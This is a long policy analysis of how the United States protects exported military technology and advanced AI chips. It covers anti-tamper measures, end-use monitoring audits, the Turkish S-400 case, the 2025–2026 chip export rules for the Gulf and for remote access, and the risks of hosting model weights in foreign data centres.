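The war that began in February 2026 has left American munitions scattered across Iran. In April, Iran's Revolutionary Guards said they had recovered more than 15 heavy American munitions in one province, including bunker-busting weapons and cruise missiles. They said specialists had made the munitions safe and sent them to research units for reverse engineering (Dawn, *IRGC claims neutralising over 15 US heavy missiles in Iran's Hormozgan province*, 2026).

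In May the Iranian news agency Mehr reported the capture of an unexploded Tomahawk, the US Navy's main cruise missile, according to Asia Business Daily's *Iran Captures and Replicates Unexploded Tomahawk Missiles, Calling Them 'Professors'*. Later that month Army Recognition, a defence publication, described photographs of what seemed to be debris from a JASSM-ER, a stealthy American cruise missile, near the city of Arak. The debris seemed to include pieces of the outer skin, internal frames, wiring and propulsion system. Iran also captured an American underwater drone, but the US Navy said it was defective and unclassified, according to Tom's Hardware's *Iran could potentially reverse-engineer captured US underwater drone*.

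In November Ali Balali, an adviser to the Guards' aerospace force, said work on the captured equipment was under way. Iran's state-owned Press TV reported the claim in *Iran reverse-engineering captured US military equipment* (2026), as did Russia's state-owned Sputnik in *Iran Uses Captured US Weapons as Sample for Own Developments* (2026). Iran has an obvious interest in appearing to benefit from the attacks. It plausibly has the weapons, since some munitions fail to explode in any large bombing campaign, but it does not appear to have shown a finished weapon or a discovery that came from them.

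Too little time has passed to draw conclusions. Nine months after obtaining a Sidewinder, Soviet engineers did not yet have a copy in service, and nine months after capturing an RQ-170, Iran had not shown even a mock-up. Iran could also pass the remains to Russia or China, whose laboratories are better equipped.

The United States has copied weapons too. Breaking Defense (2026) reported that American forces had used LUCAS, a new attack drone that flies into its target, after the first wave of strikes on Iran. LUCAS costs about $35,000, and its designers based it on the Iranian Shahed 136. "We captured it, pulled the guts out," said Admiral Bradley Cooper, the American commander in the region. The Shahed is cheap and has a simple airframe, so a country with a strong aerospace industry needs little time to copy it. The value of such a drone depends mostly on its price and numbers, which anti-tamper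 measures would do little to protect.

### Why delay is worth paying for

A military secret loses value with age, so protection can work by delaying a rival. If a rival needs eight years to open, understand and reproduce a protected component, and the maker replaces that component after six, the rival ends up with a copy of something the maker no longer uses. Without protection, the rival might have finished in three years and spent the next three with an equal weapon, or with a countermeasure that made the original useless. This is why the Pentagon's definition of consequence includes the time needed to regain an advantage.

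The delay protects the seller's lead over a strong rival better than it protects against a weaker one, because a state with few alternatives can find even an old weapon worth waiting for. Iran had few alternatives, so the Toophan was useful to it even though the missile was based on a design from around 1970.

Anti-tamper measures also protect only against someone examining the weapon itself. A rival can record a radar's signals from a distance, much as a company can train its own AI model on another model's answers. It can also steal the design without ever having access to the weapon. In 2016 a Chinese businessman, Su Bin, pleaded guilty in an American court to conspiring with hackers in China to steal files on the C-17 transport aircraft and on American fighters.

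### Why nobody outside government can measure success

Attempts to reverse engineer exported weapons become known only when they end in a visible copy or suit somebody's propaganda. If a foreign laboratory destroys a protected component while trying to open it, the failure is unlikely to become public. If it succeeds, it has good reason to keep quiet, especially when it has found a weakness that the owner could still repair. Iran's long public record may therefore reflect its wish to advertise its successes more than any failure of American protection.

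Outsiders usually cannot tell whether a copied weapon was protected, because programmes record their anti-tamper decisions in a classified annex and GAO did not name the programmes it visited in 2007. For example, Iran captured an RQ-170 drone 12 years after the 1999 order, but no public document describes any protection it had. If no copy appears, the protection may have worked, or the rival may have lacked the factories, interest or need to make one.

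A fair test would compare similar weapons, with and without protection, in the hands of the same rival. GAO described a case that came close, in which two services used the same technology and only one protected it, but nobody has reported that a rival obtained either system.

The government presumably knows more than is public. The directive provides for identifying tampering incidents and for intelligence on the subject, and by 2008 the Pentagon had paid Sandia National Laboratories to study how effective the techniques generally were. GAO mentioned the study but did not report its results. Independent evaluators also test the protection in individual programmes. These tests can show how long a weapon resists a particular team with a limited budget, but a rival's laboratory may have several captured weapons and years to work on them.

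## How does the seller check on a weapon after delivery, and what can it do about a breach?

Anti-tamper engineering can leave a trace when somebody opens a weapon, but the trace is useful only if an American official later looks for it. The Arms Export Control Act requires the president to run a programme of checks on exported weapons, called end-use monitoring. The checks must give "reasonable assurance", as far as practicable, that buyers keep their promises about how they transfer, use and protect American equipment.

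### Two programmes

The Pentagon's Golden Sentry programme covers government-to-government sales and donations. DSCA manages it, and military staff at American embassies do most of the checking. The State Department's Blue Lantern programme covers weapons that companies sell abroad directly under an export licence.

Blue Lantern officials mainly investigate whether the foreign parties to a sale are genuine. They can do this before the State Department issues a licence, between licence and shipment, or after delivery, according to the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Defense Export Checks Find Compliance Improvements*. Checks at the first two stages can stop a delivery. Less than a third of the cases that officials closed in fiscal year 2025 ended unfavourably, compared with more than a third the year before, according to the firm's earlier note, *Defense Export Checks Find Continued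 Problems*. These figures are a poor guide to arms exports as a whole, because officials pick many of the transactions for looking suspicious, and a case can end unfavourably merely because the paperwork left out an intermediary.

### Routine and enhanced checks

Under Golden Sentry, almost every item gets at least routine monitoring. Embassy staff must record one observation of American equipment each quarter, usually while visiting a base on other business. GAO's *U.S. Arms Transfers* (2025), an audit of how the government handles suspected breaches, describes a visit in which officials watched American helicopters being serviced and then filled in a form. In another country, an official noticed markings on some vehicles suggesting that the buyer had moved them to an unauthorised unit. A buyer may own thousands of American items, so one observation a quarter will catch only breaches that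 are easy to see.

Enhanced monitoring is for items whose loss would do the most harm. DSCA's *Enhanced End Use Monitoring Criteria SAMM Chapter 8 Update* (2026) gives three grounds for it:

- The item contains critical program information, and its disclosure would cost the United States a military or intelligence advantage.
- The item contains encryption, and its loss could expose American communications.
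- The item is easy to carry and hide, and terrorists or saboteurs could use it. Shoulder-fired anti-aircraft missiles are the standard example.

A general, an admiral or a civilian of similar rank must now sign each recommendation. Officials can also impose enhanced monitoring on an ordinary item for a single sale, which lets them treat a partly trusted ally more strictly than other buyers of the same weapon.

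DSCA's *End Use Monitoring*, a chapter of its manual, sets out the rules for the stricter kind of monitoring. Before delivery, American inspectors normally certify the buyer's storage site, and the buyer must correct or compensate for any defects. The serial number of each item goes into a Pentagon database. Every year an American official visits, checks the site's security against a list and compares the serial numbers of the stored items with the database. One official told GAO that he always looked at the seals on missile containers and, if a seal was broken, examined the missile for tampering. For some weapons the United States also requires American custody or electronic monitoring, at the buyer's expense.

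DSCA sends its own teams to inspect both the embassy's work and the buyer's. The embassy tells the buyer about the visit in advance, and about two weeks beforehand the two sides confirm which items the team will see at each site. Advance notice is practical for a military base, but it gives a dishonest official time to put missing items back.

Serial-number checks also have a more basic limit, which is that they are good at detecting missing objects but cannot detect copied information. Proposed location checks on AI chips are likewise meant to detect missing objects. If a spy photographs a missile's circuit boards or copies its manual, the missile is still on the shelf at the next count. Broken seals may reveal that somebody opened the missile, but nothing in the inventory would reveal a copied manual. Two of the three grounds for enhanced monitoring concern secrets, but the yearly count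 works best for the third, theft of the weapon itself.

### Ukraine

The war in Ukraine severely tested this system. The US embassy in Kyiv closed in February 2022, and thousands of items that required enhanced checks then entered the country. American staff could not count any of them until July, when they began inspecting some shipments at transit points in neighbouring countries. By October they had resumed limited inventories inside Ukraine. In December DSCA changed its rules so that a partner in a war zone could count its own equipment and report the results.

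The first full audit, published by the Pentagon's inspector general in January 2024, found that inventories were overdue for 60 percent of the items as of June 2023. Those items were worth about $1 billion. Night-vision devices made up most of the badly tracked equipment, according to Federal Times' *Pentagon fell short in tracking $1 billion in Ukraine aid, IG finds* (2024). The auditors did not investigate whether any of the equipment had been diverted. Ukrainian inventories were late, the US military services did not always send serial numbers before shipment, and DSCA was slow to enter the numbers it had.

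DoD OIG's *Follow-up Evaluation of Enhanced End-Use Monitoring of Defense Articles Provided to Ukraine* (2024) found that the overdue share had fallen to 12 percent, worth about $200 million, by May 2024. The improvement is real, but it partly reflects better record-keeping. Ukrainian soldiers did much of the counting themselves, some of it with bar-code scanners, so a current inventory did not always mean that an American had seen the item. The database had no inventory data for 30 percent of the equipment that came through other countries, because the Pentagon and the State Department had not agreed who would tell the embassies about such transfers.

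By June 2026 Ukraine had received 8 of the 21 types of weapon that require enhanced checks, according to Lead IG (2026), a quarterly report to Congress by the inspectors general of three agencies. They include Javelin anti-tank missiles and their launch units, Stinger anti-aircraft missiles and AMRAAM air-to-air missiles. The US command in Europe said that the Pentagon had found no credible evidence of illicit diversion. But the definition of diversion excludes combat losses, including weapons that Russia captures. This exclusion is reasonable for judging Ukraine's conduct, since an army at war cannot guarantee that it will lose no weapons, but it means that the finding is not evidence about what Russian engineers have been able to examine.

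The State Department bureau that equips Ukraine's police and border guards told the inspectors general that its staff cannot travel close to the front, so it relies on partners for secondary inspections there. Its contract with an outside monitor ended in March 2023, and it was still seeking a new monitor in mid-2026.

### Israel and the Gulf

War also disrupted monitoring in Israel, which depended much less on American help with record-keeping. Defense News' *Over $13 billion in US military aid to Israel improperly tracked* (2025) reported that the Pentagon had records for 69 percent of the items under enhanced monitoring before the war in Gaza, but for only 44 percent in November 2024. The inspector general blamed staff shortages and wartime conditions.

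No comparable percentage appears to be public for any Gulf state. The best-known audit of the region, GAO's 2011 study of the six Gulf monarchies, found that two similar night-vision devices could get different levels of scrutiny depending on whether the buyer had bought them through the Pentagon or directly from a company. The UAE has since become the most discussed case because of the war in Yemen. In 2019 CNN reported that Saudi and Emirati forces had passed American-made armoured vehicles to Yemeni militias, and that some had reached the Houthis, whom the two countries were fighting. Such vehicles normally get only routine monitoring, and embassy staff in Abu Dhabi had little chance of seeing them on a Yemeni battlefield.

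GAO's 2025 audit suggests that the US government often learns of breaches from public sources or from the buyers themselves. Of the incidents in DSCA's records, 15 came to light through the buyers' own reports, 12 through the news or social media, and two through intelligence channels.

### What happens to a report

The State Department decides whether an incident is a violation. In February 2025 DSCA's list contained 158 incidents, most of them from 2019 onwards. Of the 53 still open, 23 had been with the State Department for more than three years. For 76 incidents, the list did not show the status or result of any investigation. Since 2019 the department had reported only three violations to Congress.

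An adversary obtained an American anti-tank missile whose serial number was on the list, but the official responsible told GAO that he had not investigated. In another country, the buyer may have tampered with an American weapon in November 2023, and tampering is the breach that matters most for protecting technology. The State Department had still not finished investigating in February 2025, when the government was considering sending that buyer more weapons of a similar kind. GAO examined 12 incidents and found that officials had approved at least $46 billion in new sales to the partners involved while the investigations were under way. GAO chose those incidents for variety, so they do not show what happens on average.

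One difficulty is that the embassy officers who monitor the buyer's equipment also have to maintain good relations with its armed forces. A Pentagon official told GAO that these officers might not report badly secured night-vision devices for fear of disrupting the relationship. The State Department accepted all six of GAO's recommendations, which include clear rules on what to report and deadlines for investigations.

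### The remedies on paper

American law stops further sales and deliveries if the president or Congress finds that a buyer has substantially violated its agreement. The ban lasts until the president determines that the violation has ended and the buyer has given assurances that it will not recur. The president can allow cash sales to continue by certifying that a ban would significantly harm American security, but Congress can override this with a joint resolution.

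Officials rarely go that far. In one case GAO reviewed, the State Department confirmed an unauthorised transfer, paused security assistance and redirected millions of dollars intended for the country. In another, the department sent a letter to a partner that had moved American fighter jets to bases Washington had not approved.

The United States can also withhold the spare parts, repairs and software that a modern aircraft depends on, without having to find a violation first. Recovering the equipment is harder, because the seller can ask for it back but has few peaceful ways to force the buyer to return it.

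### Turkey and the S-400

The strongest recent penalty was against Turkey, a NATO member that had not leaked anything, as far as the public knows. Turkey joined the F-35 programme in 2002, planned to buy 100 of the aircraft and made more than 900 of their parts. In 2017 it agreed to buy the S-400, a Russian air-defence system, for about $2.5 billion. The United States warned Turkey for two years that it could not have both the F-35 and the S-400, and offered it the American Patriot system instead. Turkey said the American terms on price and technology were worse than Russia's. The first Russian components arrived on 12 July 2019, and five days later the White House announced that Turkey's part in the F-35 programme was over.

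Its stated reason was that the F-35 "cannot coexist with a Russian intelligence collection platform". An S-400 radar near a Turkish F-35 base could repeatedly record how the aircraft appears from different angles and distances, and Russian technicians servicing the system might then take the data home. Turkey replied that it would keep the S-400 separate from NATO's networks and proposed a joint technical group to study the risk. Turkey's defenders added that Russian radars in Syria could already observe Israeli F-35s. But those encounters were brief and Israel chose their timing, while a Turkish S-400 would have had years of routine F-35 flights to record.

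Both sides lost money. Turkey had spent about $1.4 billion on the aircraft, and the Pentagon estimated that Turkish industry would lose $9 billion in future work. Moving the production of Turkish parts elsewhere cost the United States an estimated $500 million to $600 million. The Pentagon had hoped to finish the move by March 2020, but it let Turkish firms complete some contracts later because replacements were not ready. The US Air Force bought eight of the jets built for Turkey.

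In December 2020 the United States added sanctions that barred export licences for Turkey's defence procurement agency. Congress had also forbidden any transfer of F-35s to Turkey while it possessed the Russian S-400. Turkey still kept the S-400, which it had test-fired two months before the sanctions. Relations improved for other reasons. In January 2024 the State Department approved the sale of F-16 fighters to Turkey, days after Turkey ratified Sweden's entry into NATO. Turkey also ordered Eurofighter Typhoons from Britain and continued work on its Kaan fighter, whose first versions depend on American engines.

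In December 2025 the American ambassador, Tom Barrack, said the two governments were discussing Turkey's return to the programme, but that the law barred this while Turkey possessed or operated the S-400. The press reported that month that President Erdoğan had asked Russia to take the system back. Any settlement must meet the same condition unless Congress changes it.

Turkey had already faced a harsher penalty in February 1975, when Congress cut off American arms because Turkey had used them in its invasion of Cyprus the previous year. Turkey retaliated by halting work at American listening posts on its territory, some of which monitored Soviet missile tests. Congress lifted the embargo in 1978, although Turkish troops were still on the island. If a supplier keeps its own equipment in the buyer's country, the buyer can retaliate against that equipment when the supplier penalises it.

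### Recovering a secret and punishing its loss

None of these remedies recovers information that a rival has already copied. The object may come back too late, as it did if Chinese engineers really examined the American helicopter tail in Pakistan. A quick return can still cut short the study of a complicated item, and halting software updates makes a stolen copy go out of date sooner. The seller can do most to restore its advantage at home, for example by changing the codes, correcting the weakness or replacing the component.

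Refusing further sales protects technology that the seller has not yet delivered. Expelling Turkey from the F-35 programme for buying Russia's S-400 air-defence system worked because no F-35 had gone to a Turkish base. The first Turkish jets were still in the United States, where Turkish pilots were training on them. If Turkey had bought the S-400 five years later, the United States could have stopped supplying parts, but Turkey would have kept the aircraft, and Russian radars could have tracked them for as long as they flew.

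Punishment can still deter other buyers, since a government that wants American aircraft now knows it can lose them. The threat did not stop Turkey, though, and the $46 billion in sales during open investigations gives other buyers reason to expect leniency.

Deterrence also assumes that the buyer's government chose the breach. A partly trusted ally may lose a secret to a spy acting against its government's wishes, and cutting off its weapons would then punish the wrong people. It would also discourage other governments from reporting their own losses, and Washington learns of more incidents from buyers' reports than from its intelligence channels.

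## Which countries may host advanced American AI chips and models, and on what terms?

The United States has had rules on exporting advanced AI chips only since 2022, and it has already reversed several of them. The rules build on the Commerce Department's country groups. Group A:5 contains close allies such as Britain and Japan. Group D:5 contains countries under an American arms embargo, including China, Russia and Iran, and group D:4 contains countries that raise concerns about missile technology. In October 2023 the department began to require licences for advanced chips going to D:4, D:5 and a national-security group called D:1, unless the country was also a close ally. The UAE and Saudi Arabia needed licences because they were in D:4.

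### Three tiers for the world

A week before the Biden administration left office in January 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security issued the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, usually called the Diffusion Rule. It extended the licence requirement to the whole world and added a control on the weights of the most advanced closed models. Biden officials had reportedly consulted the president-elect's team about the rule (Trade Compliance Resource Hub, *U.S. Tightens Controls on Advanced Computing Chips and Global AI Diffusion*, 2025).

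The rule divided countries into three tiers. The United States and 18 allies, among them Britain, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan, could buy chips almost freely. Arms-embargoed countries and Macau could buy almost none. The middle tier of about 120 countries included the UAE and Saudi Arabia alongside India, Israel, Switzerland and some NATO members, such as Poland and Portugal.

The department measured chips by total processing performance (TPP), which multiplies a chip's speed by the precision of its calculations. Nvidia's H100, the leading AI chip of 2023, scores about 15,800. Each country in the middle tier could import 790 million TPP between 2025 and 2027, or about 50,000 H100s. A government that reached an agreement with Washington on export controls and security could double its limit. Orders of up to about 1,700 chips did not count towards a country's limit.

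Companies could exceed the national limit by qualifying as trusted operators. A company based in a middle-tier country could build up the equivalent of about 320,000 H100s there by the end of 2027. A company from the top tier could place up to 7 percent of its AI computing power in any one middle-tier country and up to 25 percent in all countries outside the top tier combined. American companies also had to keep at least half of their AI computing power in the United States. Trusted operators had to protect their buildings, vet their staff, report on their chips and meet the US government's security standard for cloud services that handle its most sensitive unclassified data. For a large project in the Gulf, the operator would have mattered more than the country, since 7 percent of a giant cloud company's chips could easily exceed the UAE's national limit.

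The control on weights covered closed models trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, a level that few if any models had reached at the time. Companies headquartered in top-tier countries could keep such weights abroad, except in embargoed countries, if they met security conditions. A company like the Emirati AI firm G42 would have needed a licence to hold them.

### Rescission and the Gulf licences

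On 13 May 2025, two days before most companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule. The Commerce Department argued that the rule would have burdened American companies and damaged relations with dozens of countries by treating them as second-tier. Industry and partner governments had also protested, according to Morrison Foerster. Nvidia had called the rule "misguided". The Semiconductor Industry Association's (2025) comments on the rule accepted that export controls were an important way to protect national security, so the industry objected more to the rule's reach than to export controls themselves.

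The department left the text in its regulations for another 18 months. On paper, a chip sale to Poland still required a licence, but officials enforced the requirement only for the groups that had needed licences before, including the Gulf states. In July 2026 Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told Congress that the administration no longer planned a replacement, according to the law firm Morgan Lewis' note *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026).

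The announcement came just before President Trump's visit to the Gulf. During the trip, the United States and the UAE agreed on a framework for technology cooperation that included a one-gigawatt data centre, the first part of a planned five-gigawatt site in Abu Dhabi. The department licensed the export of Nvidia's Blackwell processors, the generation after the H100, to G42 and the Saudi company Humain only in November 2025.

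It is unclear whether the 35,000 chips in those licences were for each company or for the two together. Just Security's estimate of a 100-megawatt data centre in each country fits the first reading. With 35,000 chips in each, that is just under three kilowatts per chip, including cooling and the rest of the server, which is about what such systems need. If the companies shared the chips, it would be nearly six. Either way, the licences fell far short of the 100,000 chips a year that G42 had sought and the 600,000 over three years that Humain had announced.

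The department attached what it called "rigorous security and reporting requirements", and it reportedly approved the sales only after pressing the UAE to honour its investment pledges. Before the approvals, the UAE's national security adviser had invested about $500 million in a cryptocurrency company that the Trump family had started together with the family of the president's Middle East envoy. The timing does not prove a connection, but it has made the chip sales harder to defend as pure security decisions. By July 2026 only a first batch of chips had reached G42.

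### The UAE's new status

On 10 July 2026 the department removed the UAE from group D:4 and a similar group for chemical and biological weapons, and added it to A:5. In the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026), it cited decades of cooperation against Iran and Emirati help in the 2026 war. It also cited the UAE's position as the largest American trading partner in the Middle East and its investment of more than $1 trillion in the United States. It called the UAE a regional leader in controlling sensitive trade and said an American export control officer there works with local authorities to prevent diversion.

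Membership of A:5 did not give the whole country free access to AI chips. The department kept the licence requirement for the UAE and exempted only named recipients:

- Emirati government agencies, including the armed forces, may buy advanced chips without a licence. State-owned companies and government contractors may not.
- Two Emirati companies, G42 and Core42, may do so as well. If they have not become American companies by 6 April 2027, they must apply to keep this status.
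- Listed American companies and their Emirati subsidiaries are also exempt. They include Amazon, Apple and xAI, according to Freifeld (2026), in *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips*.

The buyer and everyone who will use the chips must be on the list. The department also promised to look favourably on licence applications involving MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment company. Morgan Lewis points out that the rule does not define what it means to become an American company. Emirati officials have reportedly promised that American investors will own most of G42.

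Under the rule, a small Emirati firm still needs a licence but the buyers planning enormous data centres do not, so two very different descriptions of it are both right. The law firm Morgan Lewis wrote that the rule does not generally ease chip exports to the UAE, while critics in Just Security described "near-unfettered access" for the government and G42.

For those buyers, the conditions attached to the earlier licences lapsed, including the security requirements and the limits on remote access by Chinese customers. The conditions probably no longer apply to chips that had already arrived either, because the general export regulations release a buyer from licence conditions once the same item no longer needs a licence. Morgan Lewis notes that some Emirati companies had developed their own compliance systems to satisfy the earlier requirements. The companies may keep these systems, particularly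 G42, which may have to apply again in April, but the government has lost its simplest way of requiring them to.

### Commerce's case and its critics

*Moving up the Country Ladder* (2026), a note by the law firm Arnold & Porter, welcomed the change because the old classification treated the UAE, a close security partner, as a serious diversion risk. The department similarly argues that the UAE has earned better treatment through its conduct and that its officials will help the United States catch smugglers.

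In their Just Security analysis, Leber, Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy thought the United States gave up too much. They expected the change to make it easier for China to use American chips through Emirati data centres, and harder to protect model weights there, because Washington would have less visibility and legal authority. They also objected to encouraging construction within range of Iranian missiles. They predicted that Israel, Saudi Arabia and other Gulf states would ask for the same treatment, and that American control over computing power would shrink further.

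The department's account of Emirati cooperation is plausible, but the published rule contains no figures on diversions stopped or inspections carried out. The close military relationship is better documented and is good evidence that the Emirati government is friendly, but it is little evidence of whether Chinese customers or agents can get at the machines. The critics had no example of a leak from G42's data centres either. Their strongest argument is that if the UAE is trustworthy, the licence conditions would have been a small burden, and keeping them would have let American officials check.

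### How chips reach Chinese companies

Chinese companies have had three ways around the American restrictions. One is smuggling. Researchers at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand advanced chips into China in 2024. The total is very uncertain, but individual cases are better documented. In December 2025 the Justice Department announced that a Houston company and its owner had pleaded guilty in a scheme involving at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips.

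The second way was legal, or seemed to be, for about a year. When the administration stopped enforcing the Diffusion Rule in May 2025, it left unclear whether Chinese-owned companies outside China needed licences. The department closed this gap with guidance on 31 May 2026. NTD's *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms* reported that nobody knew how many chips had been shipped in the meantime. The guidance did not require data centres to stop using those chips.

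A Chinese company can also rent the chips. In 2009 the Bureau of Industry and Security concluded that providing computing power over a network was not an export, and it repeated this in 2014. So until November 2026, export controls did not stop a foreign data centre from selling computing time to customers who could not have bought the chips, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), a note by the law firm Wiley.

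The most prominent case is Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of renting American chips to Chinese customers. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) cites reports that Megaspeed made deals worth $12 billion with Nvidia and that some of the chips may have been sent to China. Both the rental and the smuggling remain suspicions, not findings. In November 2026 Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive over a relationship with a former Megaspeed executive. *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (Dille, 2026) describes the rule that followed within days as the first policy response to the scandal.

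### The rule of November 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect on 19 November. Under its rental provision, anyone who exports or transfers advanced chips needs a licence if they know the chips will go to a foreign data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in Macau or an arms-embargoed country. The provision applies to data centres "wherever located" abroad.

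Under the rule's text, the new restrictions depend on who owns the customer, not on where the data centre is. A data centre in Ireland that rents enough chips to a Chinese company needs a licence, and so does one in Malaysia run by an American company, because the data centre's ownership does not affect this control. Press reports have been confusing about location. Johnson, for example, described the restrictions as applying to data centres in embargoed countries.

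The threshold for "significant" is 12 million TPP, or roughly 760 H100s. Data centres that share work as a single system count together. Even at full speed, 760 H100s would need more than four years to perform the 10^26 operations that the Diffusion Rule used to identify the most advanced models. A Chinese company using a data centre below the threshold therefore could not train such a model there in any useful time. It could still run finished models for many users and rent from several unconnected operators. The rule also exempts the recommendation systems of online shops and social media companies.

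The control still applies after the chips are delivered, so if a data centre starts serving Chinese customers above the threshold years later, its owner or operator must obtain a licence. Centres that were already doing so had 90 days from 19 November to get one or "face future export restrictions". Morrison Foerster considers some of the department's claims about the legality of earlier arrangements contestable.

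The rental control also applies in the UAE. The department put it in part 744 of the export regulations, whose restrictions concern how buyers use goods, and the July rule specified that a place on the approved list does not override that part. G42 therefore appears to need a licence before it rents large amounts of computing power to a Chinese company. This partly answers Just Security's July objection. But a licence for the chips let officials set terms before delivery, whereas the new control depends on the seller or operator recognising a Chinese-owned customer and reporting it.

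The other main part requires exporters to get a licence before sending advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, which the department considers to have a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion". Here the location of the chips matters, but so does ownership, because companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States are exempt. In return, the exporters must file monthly reports, according to *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026). An American cloud company can thus equip its own site in Malaysia without a licence, but a Malaysian competitor cannot.

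The Commerce Secretary may add countries to the five after consulting the Secretary of State or the president's national security adviser. The Commerce Department threatened governments that tolerate evasion with import restrictions, new licence requirements or a lower status in the export rules. This pressures host governments to police their own companies, which a rule aimed only at exporters would not do.

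### Who needs a licence now

| Destination or user | Rule for advanced chips in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Close allies in group A:5, other than the UAE | Generally no licence |
| UAE government and listed companies | No licence; G42 and Core42 must requalify or become American by April 2027 |
| Other buyers in the UAE | Licence |
| Saudi Arabia and most other countries in groups D:1 and D:4 | Licence |
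| Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Brazil | Licence, except for American-owned recipients whose suppliers report |
| China, Macau and other arms-embargoed countries, and companies based there | Licence |
| Foreign data centres serving such companies above the threshold | Licence, wherever they are |

Saudi Arabia did not receive the UAE's upgrade and remains in group D:4, so Humain needs a licence for its chips. An American company equipping a data centre there also needs one, because the exemption for American firms covers only the five newly restricted countries. Morgan Lewis expects the Emirati rule to serve as a template if Washington offers similar treatment to other Gulf states. For now, Saudi Arabia has American approval to buy F-35s but needs permission for AI chips, while the UAE needs no permission for the chips but lacks approval for the F-35s.

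### Is there a control on model weights?

No American rule now specifically restricts the export of model weights. The Diffusion Rule created a classification for them, 4E091 on the Commerce Department's control list, but the department never enforced it and removed it in the November rule, according to Morrison Foerster. The November rule covers chips, servers and their associated software and technology, so an American developer can apparently put its most advanced closed model on servers in Riyadh or Abu Dhabi without a licence for the model itself.

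Unpublished weights are still subject to the ordinary export rules, which forbid sending most American technology to countries such as Iran and North Korea or to blacklisted companies. The government also appears to retain the power to issue case-by-case orders, like its temporary order to Anthropic in June 2026.

The chip rules also affect weights indirectly, since a frontier model needs many advanced chips to run. As long as a Gulf data centre needed a licence for its chips, officials could demand protection for any model on them. They can no longer do this for the UAE's approved companies, so the developer decides whether a site is safe enough for its weights. A developer has good commercial reasons to protect its weights, but it also earns money from customers in the host country, and it would not bear all the harm to the United States if a rival stole them.

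### The arguments over wide export

Supporters of wide export argue that countries refused American chips will buy Chinese ones and then depend on Beijing. Their best example is G42, which in 2023 and 2024 promised to remove Chinese equipment and sold its Chinese investments to work with American companies. But the argument holds only if China has chips to export. Kessler told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year and that most or all would go to Chinese companies. The plan for the UAE alone involved up to 500,000 American chips a year. Chinese production has presumably grown since, so the argument is stronger now than when the administration first relied on it.

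Another argument for allowing exports is that they bring money and influence. Foreign sales help to pay for the next generation of chips, and an executive order in July 2025 set up a programme to export complete packages of American AI technology. The department cited Emirati investment in American AI and energy as one reason for the Emirati rule.

Opponents answer that computing power is itself a source of influence, and that the United States should demand more for it. They also worry that every additional owner is another possible source of leaks. The administration's own policy towards China has weakened the second point. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*, issued in January 2026, replaced a presumption of refusal with case-by-case review, with conditions, for licences to export Nvidia's H200 and similar chips to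 China. Diversion of an H200 through Malaysia therefore gives a Chinese company something it might have bought openly. Diversion of the newer Blackwell chips, which the rule does not cover, does more harm.

The case for wide export depends largely on whether the United States can still check what happens after delivery. If it can, wide export brings in money and allies at a risk that officials can monitor and reduce. The November rule helps by making data centres responsible for knowing their customers, but in the UAE the department has given up the licences through which it set security terms.

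President Trump has since cast doubt on the whole approach. On 20 November 2026, a day after the rule took effect, he said he would stop American companies from building data centres abroad or impose a "tremendous tax" on them. "China will take all of them", he said of data centres in other countries. Bragg (2026), in *Trump floats major tax on U.S. companies constructing data centers overseas*, reports that Trump acknowledged he had not yet discussed the idea with his officials, and points out that the power to tax belongs to Congress.

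Such a tax would work against the rules his own administration had just written. The July and November rules give American-owned data centres easier access to chips than most local ones, on the theory that American operators are easier to supervise. If a tax drove those operators home, countries that still wanted AI data centres would have to rely on local companies or Chinese suppliers, and American officials would have less control over either.

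## How does a model in a foreign data centre differ from an exported weapon?

A data centre that runs a closed American model abroad holds two things worth stealing, the model's weights and the chips that run them. An exported missile contains secrets too, but a thief has to reverse-engineer them and then find a factory that can use them. Soviet engineers took about two years to copy a captured Sidewinder, and Iran took from one to several decades to produce its versions of American missiles.

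Weights need no such work. A thief with a complete copy and enough suitable chips can run the model almost at once. Anyone can download, run and modify open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights, according to *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, an evaluation by the British government's AI Security Institute. A thief could run and modify a stolen closed model just as freely, including by training away its safeguards. The original weights stay where they were, so the owner may never notice the theft.

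But someone who steals a model's weights does not learn from them how the developer chose the training data, ran the experiments or solved problems along the way. American disclosure policy separates the information needed to operate a weapon from the information needed to make one, and weights mostly belong to the first category. The thief can use and adapt the model, but cannot necessarily train its successor.

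Chips are hard to copy but fairly easy to move. A rival that takes an Nvidia processor apart still needs an advanced factory to make more, and China's factories cannot yet make enough. A stolen chip therefore gives the thief only that chip's computing power, and the owner can detect the loss by counting. Brookings notes that smugglers can move Nvidia's H100 and H200, while the Cerebras WSE-3, a single processor about the size of a dinner plate, is much harder to steal.

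Unlike a theft, an attack on the building destroys chips and interrupts service, but the weights survive if the developer has a copy elsewhere. A host that seized the building would get the chips and possibly the weights, depending on how the developer had protected them. Brookings also warns of covert access, which a rival could use to watch or manipulate an AI system while it keeps running. A stored missile offers a spy no comparable opportunity because it is not serving thousands of customers a day.

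### Learning from a model at a distance

A rival can also train its own model on another model's answers, a technique called distillation, without going near the data centre. Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University described a small example in November 2024. They selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model, translated them with another OpenAI model, and built 10,750 bilingual examples to improve a model from the Chinese company Alibaba. The case appears in AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), which carries a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other records.

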